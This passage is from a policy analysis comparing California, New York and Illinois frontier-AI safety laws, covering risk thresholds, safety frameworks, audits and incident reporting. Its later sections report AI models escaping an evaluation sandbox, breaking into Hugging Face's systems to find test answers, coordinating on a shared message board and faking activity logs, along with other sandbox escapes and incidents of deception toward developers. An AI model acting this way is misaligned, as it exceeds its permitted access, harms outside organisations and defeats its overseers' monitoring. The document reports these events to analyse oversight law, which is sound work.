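- The original RAISE Act required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.
- Michigan's bill still uses 100 casualties and $1 billion.

The difference between 50 and 100 probably matters little, because a developer has to judge what a model might do, and few foreseeable disasters could injure 70 people but not 150. The words "foreseeable and material" matter more. The definition attaches no probability to them, so it does not settle whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is material. The developer decides first, because SB 53 lets the developer define the thresholds in its own safety framework.

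The European rules set a much lower threshold for harm. A single death, a serious cybersecurity breach or a violation of fundamental rights can count as a serious incident. The EU's code of practice also adds large-scale manipulation to the risks that developers must consider.

#### Loss of control and AI-run research

SB 53 was the first of the American texts to include loss of control. Illinois, the amended RAISE Act and Massachusetts's S 2630 followed, but Michigan's bill does not include it. The casualty and damage levels also apply to loss of control, so a model that copied itself out of a laboratory and hurt nobody would not have caused a catastrophe in the legal sense. Its developer would still have to consider whether a similar escape could foreseeably lead to one.

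California's list of risks does not include AI research done by AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the extreme form, known as recursive self-improvement, as a model designing its own successor without human input. A model could do this without helping with a weapon, committing a crime or evading anyone's control. SB 53 addresses this risk only indirectly, by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

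Pressure to name it in law has grown quickly. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California will need to respond to it. Newsom's administration recommended in November 2026 that the state have the power to cap it. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would treat it as a catastrophic risk.

The argument for covering AI that builds its own successors is that people may lose track of how the systems work well before anyone is hurt, so a definition based on casualties would trigger action too late. But this kind of development is hard to define. Developers already use AI for much of their programming, so a broad definition would cover ordinary work. The governor's phrase "without human input" is too narrow, because a company could stay outside it by having one employee approve each step.

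### Is computation a good measure of danger?

SB 53's findings partly reflect Newsom's objection that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones. They state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

The Assembly committee defends the measure by arguing that progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources in training, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those that took the most computation. This is true of models from the same year but less true across years, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, for example, a developer could match today's 10^26 model after three years with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and no state law now in force would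 apply. AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25, which would postpone that problem by a little over three years at the same rate.

Testing each model's abilities would be a more accurate way to decide which ones to regulate. But a company would have to run the tests to learn whether the law required them, and one whose careless tests missed a dangerous ability would avoid regulation. Developers know in advance how much computation they will use to train a model, and SB 53 uses that amount only to determine which models large developers must assess for dangerous abilities.

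A threshold that is too high leaves a dangerous model unexamined, which is worse than the extra paperwork some harmless developers face when it is too low. This favors a low threshold with light duties at the lowest level. The EU's two levels work roughly this way.

Developers' secrecy is a harder objection to answer. SB 53's transparency report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the computation used to train it. Outsiders have to estimate that by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' capacity that the developer used. For 20,000 chips capable of 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days, the estimate is 6.9 × 10^25 operations at 40% of capacity and 1.04 × 10^26 at 60%. Reasonable disagreement about the share of capacity used can therefore put the estimate on either side of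 the legal threshold of 10^26. A jurisdiction copying SB 53 could fix much of this by requiring the report to include the total training computation.

### How many models and companies qualify

The lack of disclosure makes every count doubtful. In May 2026, CSIS used data from the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On these figures, AB 1's lower threshold would cover about six times as many models.

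The count of three is almost certainly too low. It includes no model from Anthropic or Google, although Anthropic's Mythos, whose release in April 2026 was restricted, was so good at finding software flaws that the White House considered reviewing such models before release. It also omits all four models that the Assembly committee gave as examples of frontier models in 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some missing models may have used too little computation to meet the legal definition of "frontier model", which would make that definition much narrower than the ordinary meaning. For others, Epoch AI may lack the data.

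Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that "only a handful" of models exceeded the threshold, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Large frontier developers must file disclosure statements in Illinois and New York in 2027, so the two states should then know which companies consider themselves covered.

### Changing the thresholds

These projections suggest that the 10^26 threshold may soon be too low to single out the most advanced models, while efficiency gains may make it too high to cover every dangerous one. Legislators have disagreed about who should be able to change the threshold.

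SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new computation thresholds by regulation from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators removed that power in September 2025 and instead required the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt them.

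The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can predict the result of a test based on computation more reliably than one based on research spending or revenue, because a company can't be sure of next year's accounts, but outsiders can verify revenue more easily than computation. The department must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The department stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026.

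An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It probably can't replace a number that the legislature wrote into the statute.

The European AI Office can act fastest, because it can designate an individual model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk and impose the heaviest duties on its developer. This power answers the objection about small, dangerous models better than any fixed threshold could, but it also gives officials a lot of discretion and developers less warning. California's legislators have so far preferred to keep the decision themselves. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would set a threshold ten times lower, more than three weeks before the department's first recommendations were due.

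## Published safety frameworks and the audits that check them

A company qualifies as a large frontier developer based on its computation and revenue. In all three states, its main duty is then to publish a safety framework. The statutes list ten topics for the framework, and the company decides what to promise on each.

### What a framework must contain

SB 53's text, as AGORA reproduces it, requires the developer to describe how it approaches:

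- building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
- setting thresholds for judging whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
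- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all of this out;
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

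A developer might, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model could guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus. It might promise to test every new model against that threshold and, if a model crosses it, to block that kind of help and guard the model's weights more closely. No state requires these specific promises. A company could probably satisfy the statute's provision on outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses them and explaining why.

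Illinois copies California's wording, while New York changes a few words. S 8828, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. A vague paragraph on cybersecurity might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. Companies will probably publish a single framework for all states, so New York's standard could determine how much detail they publish everywhere. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* already advises developers to check whether they can reuse their existing documents in New York.

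Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If a company found on March 1 that a new model had crossed one of its thresholds, it could raise the threshold that day, release the model on March 2 and publish the new framework on March 31. The statutes don't settle which version binds the company in the meantime. The better reading is that the company must follow the old version until it publishes the new one, but a state copying these laws could remove the doubt by letting changes take effect only on publication.

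A company may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't routinely require the company to show the state the full text, so officials will normally read the same version as the public.

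### Transparency reports and false statements

A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a transparency report covers one. The report is due by the time the developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. The basic version gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

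Large developers must add summaries of the risk assessments they made under the framework, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. These summaries tie the company's general promises to a particular model, which gives outsiders a chance to spot a broken promise. A system card, the technical document that developers already publish with a new model, meets this requirement if it contains the required information. Only Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out.

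The developer partly controls when it must produce a report, because its own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require one. Companies update their models often, so a narrow definition of "substantial" could let a developer make large changes without producing a report.

Companies do not need a transparency report for models they use only internally. Large developers instead send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made this information public, as Senator Wiener explained at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

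All three laws also forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would therefore not violate it by reporting that careful testing found no dangerous ability, even if the company turned out to be wrong. If it sincerely believed its model was harmless but never tested it, it would have trouble showing that the belief was reasonable.

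New York and Illinois prohibit every frontier developer from lying about its models, but their laws set civil penalties only for large developers. Other laws against deception might still apply to a small developer that lied.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Level of detail | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
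| Risk summaries at release | Any format | Any format | Machine-readable |
| New publication duties | Legislature must pass a bill | State office may consider adding them | Legislature must pass a bill |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent accusation that a company had broken its own safety framework came little more than a month after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, violated the company's Preparedness Framework and therefore state law.

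OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. The group alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards. If the group was right, OpenAI had failed to comply with its framework, and any public statement that it had complied could be a second violation.

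OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI said it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy and was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

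The two sides mostly agreed about what OpenAI had done. Their dispute was over what it had promised, because OpenAI denied that the commitment at issue applied to this model. To win such a case, the state would have to show that the framework contained a commitment, that it applied to the model, and that the company didn't keep it. None of the three statutes includes a rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret ambiguous contracts against whoever wrote them, and that would be a sensible rule here, since the company writes the framework and can amend it whenever it likes.

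Even on OpenAI's reading, the state would have to check whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, as the company had concluded from its own testing. An attorney general without technical staff would find that conclusion hard to dispute, and a private group working from published documents would have almost no way to dispute it.

### Letting companies write their own rules

A company can avoid breaking its own rules by writing weak ones. The laws also give companies a reason to be vague, because precise promises carry more legal risk. A developer that stops outside testing after three days breaks the law if it promised two weeks, but probably doesn't if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

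Defenders reply that fixed standards would soon be out of date. In their Carnegie study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53's "trust but verify" approach as a way to produce the missing evidence. John Bailey's AEI report, *Regulating the Frontier*, also treats mandated transparency as the place to start.

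Events since SB 53 passed support the argument about speed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues note that in the past year models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, risks that had been hypothetical. If legislators had fixed a list of compulsory tests in September 2025, it might well have left out the risks that mattered most by the end of 2026.

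Engineers know better than legislators how to measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, which is a reason to let companies choose the tests. It is a much weaker reason to let them choose how much risk is acceptable, because engineers have no special authority to decide what chance of a pandemic the public should tolerate. A law could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the methods to the developer. California is now considering state-set standards.

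A state that doesn't want to go that far could still discourage vagueness by requiring each framework to name measurable thresholds, the tests for them and the action that follows when a model crosses one, without dictating any of the three. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative text doesn't set a standard format, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. New York is better placed to act because the office that implements its law may consider additional publication requirements.

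### How an audit works in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, as enacted, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, to check whether it follows its published safety framework. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the requirement applies. For example, a company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and the requirement would apply from April 1.

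The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. No state body has to approve the choice, and a developer may use the same auditor every year.

The auditor then examines whether the developer complied with the act's section on frameworks. That section also covers transparency reports, redactions, false statements and the confidential summaries on internal use. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so a developer could pass its audit after hiding an incident from the state. The auditor might still notice the incident, since every framework must explain how the developer identifies and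 responds to incidents.

Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. They may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbidding note-taking or copying.

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
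- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
- the methods it used and the nature of the information it reviewed;
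- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can also ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who is sure to see everything. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

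If a developer had promised two weeks of outside testing and stopped after three days, the auditor would compare the promise with the test records and report a material deviation. Such an audit can make a company follow its framework, but it can strengthen a weak framework only through recommendations, which the company is free to ignore.

The act sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit, so the first public reports could arrive in late 2028 or in 2029. Skipping the audit is a violation with its own penalty. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but it would give the attorney general a detailed account of any breach of the framework.

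### Why California and New York dropped their audits

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an audit requirement that SB 53 briefly contained. An auditor would have checked every year whether a large developer followed its own framework, and the attorney general would have received the results. The audits would have started in 2030. The final amendments removed this requirement, according to the California Legislature's official analysis, *SB 53*.

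Nobody publicly explained the removal of audits from SB 53 at the time. When the bill returned to the Assembly committee on September 11, 2025, Wiener described the main changes without mentioning audits, and no legislator asked about them. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. The San Francisco Public Press lists the removal of audits among several late changes that weakened the bill.

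California had repeatedly failed to enact audit duties, and bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care had also lost theirs. The usual explanation is a shortage of auditors. In a letter opposing a different bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with neither standard procedures nor rules for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee offers this as a possible reason for the repeated failures.

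But a shortage of auditors would better explain delaying the audit requirement than deleting it, and the 2030 start date was already meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. It seems more likely that dropping the audits was a concession to the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year before and whose signature Wiener needed. The change didn't win over the trade groups, which still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported the bill at the hearing. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article on the news site Transformer, argued that OpenAI's complaints about stifled innovation looked even weaker after the audits were removed.

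New York's S 8828 contains no audit duty, which CSIS attributes to fierce opposition. Illinois legislators faced the same shortage and chose an audit start date two years earlier than the one California had abandoned. The difference was probably political. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the Illinois bill, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes a sudden change of position by a key participant in the debate.

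### California's voluntary verifiers

California has since tried to increase the supply of auditors without requiring anyone to use them. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills for this purpose, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan.

SB 813 lets the state recognize AI auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as independent verification organizations. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria for recognition and procedures for suspending or removing an organization. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, methods and independence from the companies it assesses. An organization may charge those companies market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

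SB 813 became much weaker before it reached the governor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions. The earliest would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. This is a clear improvement, because the original presumption would have let companies buy legal protection from certifiers who competed for their business.

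A later version would have set up a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Legislators removed the commission on August 24, according to a letter from BSA, a software industry association. BSA still called the rest of the bill premature. Some summaries, including GovBuddy's, continue to describe the commission as part of the law.

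The law doesn't require any developer to hire a verification organization, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Companies might still hire such an organization to reassure customers or insurers, or to have something to show a court.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and sets rules for their conduct. According to the legislative digest reproduced by CalMatters, registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or retaliate against their own employees for whistleblowing. An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. According to the California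 Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the aim was to have reliable auditors available if the state later made audits compulsory. One specialist told CIO Dive that she expected the framework to be a first step toward more required audits.

California's criteria for recognizing verification organizations are due the day Illinois's audits begin, so Illinois's first auditors may start work before California has recognized any. Illinois could still benefit later, because recognition in California would be good evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that SB 315 requires but doesn't define.

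### Access, supply and payment

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a good argument for outside checks, whichever side was right. The accusers had to rely on what OpenAI had chosen to publish, so a company that left an embarrassing detail out of its system card would have escaped the accusation. An auditor could have examined the test records, asked staff how they had understood the disputed sentence before the release, and reported whether they had considered the safeguards.

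An older case is also evidence that outsiders find things companies don't disclose. According to the Assembly committee, American Airlines supplied a booking program to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president defended the practice to Congress, saying it was why the company had built the system, and regulation followed.

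Some developers now want more than Illinois requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes that it was "time to go beyond transparency". He proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The proposal isn't wrong just because it may serve Anthropic's interests, but a company that already pays for such testing has something to gain from a law that makes its rivals pay too.

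An audit's value depends largely on what the auditor can access. SB 315 guarantees access to "materials" but doesn't mention the models themselves. An auditor can check from the records that a test took place, but someone has to run the model to find out whether the result was right, as the Massachusetts Senate's evaluators would. Anthropic's proposal would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted risk report, as well as reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators could publish their disagreements with the developer as long as they didn't reveal confidential information.

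AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's bill to strengthen SB 53, proposes embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer. They could raise concerns before the decision to release a model, whereas an annual auditor may arrive months after the release, when a finding can only lead to a correction or a penalty. But evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may come to see things as the staff do. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants and rotate them partly for this reason. A state that adopted embedded evaluators should rotate them too.

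Auditors are scarce, but only a handful of companies will need an audit in 2028, so Illinois needs only a few competent teams. MultiState calculates that the start date gave the field about a year and a half to prepare, and Morrison Foerster is already advising developers to identify auditors. A firm deadline also gives auditors a much stronger reason to hire than a voluntary scheme does. The lack of agreed methods is harder to solve. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the established standards of that name are for financial accounts and don't cover testing a model for deception. Two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company until the field agrees on better standards.

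The most serious weakness in Illinois's design is how auditors are paid. Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Evaluators can also depend on developers for computing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

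Few nonprofits could have paid that bill themselves, and without the credits the investigation might have been less thorough or might not have happened. But an evaluator that relies on such gifts has a reason to stay on good terms with the giver, and a model may share blind spots with closely related models. SB 315 doesn't make clear whether free credits would count as a forbidden financial interest or as ordinary compensation.

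Anthropic's framework suggests funding evaluators with government money or a common fund, so that none depends on a single developer. Illinois law already provides most of what this would require. SB 315 makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the act, and the emergency management agency sets each developer's share. If the act also let the agency choose the auditors and add their fees and computing costs to the shared total, developers would still pay for the audits but could no longer choose the auditors themselves.

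## Reporting safety incidents to the state

An annual audit may come months after something goes wrong. California requires frontier developers to tell the government about critical safety incidents soon after discovering them, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. The duty applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

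The enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of incident:

- Theft or tampering: someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

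Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before any harm occurs. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to a death or injury. This gap is strange because the developer can't get the copy back, and a warning is most useful before the thief uses it.

Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident if it injures even one person. Property damage counts only if it is part of a catastrophe and exceeds $1 billion. A model that escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data would therefore not have caused a critical safety incident, provided it injured no one and did not deceive its developer.

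Summaries of the law often leave out incidents that involve deception. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, mentions only incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Deadlines and contents

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule.

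The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled act sets an ordinary deadline of 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, though some published summaries give 15 days. The period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred.

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. If a developer has good reason on June 4 to believe that an incident has occurred, and confirms it on June 20, Illinois's deadline is June 7. SB 53 doesn't define "discovered," so California's deadline could be June 19, if the developer discovered the incident when it formed the belief, or July 5, if discovery means confirmation.

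The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or forming a reasonable belief that one has. The better reading is that the 72 hours start at whichever comes first, because a company rarely determines that something has happened before it has reason to believe it. A developer might still argue that they start only at the determination, which in this example would give it until June 23. Another state could avoid this argument by copying Illinois's wording.

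SB 53 requires only four items in an incident report, according to the codified section reproduced by Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The section gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand further details.

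Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal developers use, which Cal OES describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The agency must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. All three laws allow the state to accept equivalent federal reports.

### What stays confidential

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials in California and Illinois may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York lets officials decide whether to weigh those risks.

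Each state will also produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents officials have reviewed. California's first is due January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of agency reports.

Anonymity will be hard to preserve because the laws cover so few companies. Describing an unusual incident in any detail would probably identify the developer, so the reports may contain very little information. New York's and Illinois's reports should be more useful because they must also include any changes to the law that officials recommend and anything else officials consider relevant to frontier model safety.

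| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
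| First annual report | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

### Summaries on internal use

Large frontier developers must send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, even if nothing has gone wrong. In California, a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while New York's office must agree to any change.

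These summaries may be the state's only regular source of information about unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" without setting a minimum standard for them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that this kind of rule gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously, or not at all. The problem is smaller when a developer's safety framework promises regular assessments, because the developer has to carry them out.

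The states also differ on who else in government can see the summaries. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's and Illinois's laws expressly let officials share incident reports but don't mention sharing the summaries. If a summary revealed that an unreleased model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, California officials might be unsure whether they could tell the federal government. Arnold and Llerena find this restriction confusing, since the summaries are among the documents most likely to matter for national security.

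### The Hugging Face incident

The first major test of the definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the answers to the evaluation.

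KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were responsible. The Assembly's background paper cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

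OpenAI then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, their late August report found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

#### Applying SB 53's definition

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. For three of the four kinds of incident, he was clearly right:

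- It was not theft or tampering under SB 53, because the models attacked another company's systems and there was no reported death or injury from stolen or altered weights.
- It was not a catastrophe, because the harm came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- It was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the statute also requires death or bodily injury.

Deception is a closer question because it doesn't require injury. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the models had clearly deceived OpenAI, since public accounts didn't show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding about faked logs makes deception much easier to argue.

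The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. KQED reported that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk to some extent, and that this attack was far from causing mass injury or enormous damage. The state could reply that these models carried out a cyberattack on a real company without human oversight while evading their developers' control, and that the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically covers both.

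Snow's conclusion was defensible given what was public on August 10, but it looks weaker after the METR and Redwood report. Bauer-Kahan's office still considers it unclear whether the attack was reportable. This uncertainty makes developers less likely to report, because they are the first to decide whether an incident meets the definition.

#### Would New York or Illinois have required a report?

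New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so even if their laws had been in force, it would still have been unclear whether the incident qualified. Their 72-hour deadline would have required an earlier report only if it did.

New York's original RAISE Act, since replaced, might have covered the attack. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* described the act's reportable incidents as including "alarming behavior from the models themselves". Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered it, though as the bill's author he has an interest in saying so.

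OpenAI's voluntary announcement gave the public more information than SB 53 would have required. Under a duty to report, OpenAI could have filed a few sentences in confidence, and the public might have learned nothing until the state published an anonymized account months later.

Voluntary disclosure is unreliable, however. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Meta disclosed similar incidents. Although OpenAI had been open about the Hugging Face incident, Reuters linked the company in September to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents had hijacked a German website.

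### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

At the August 10 hearing, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was widely known that no frontier company met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. The attorney general has since opened an inquiry into the attack.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

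Monitoring would fill a gap because SB 53's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have any to report. OpenAI's request would also make it clearer that the law covers models still in training. SB 53 already covers internal use, but a model partway through training may not yet have crossed the computing threshold.

OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of the incidents to monitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it would cover conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition well, but an incident that OpenAI disclosed a day before taking responsibility for that attack might not. In that incident, another OpenAI model escaped its test environment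 and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The definition would also leave out cases where a model deceived its developer without touching anyone else's systems.

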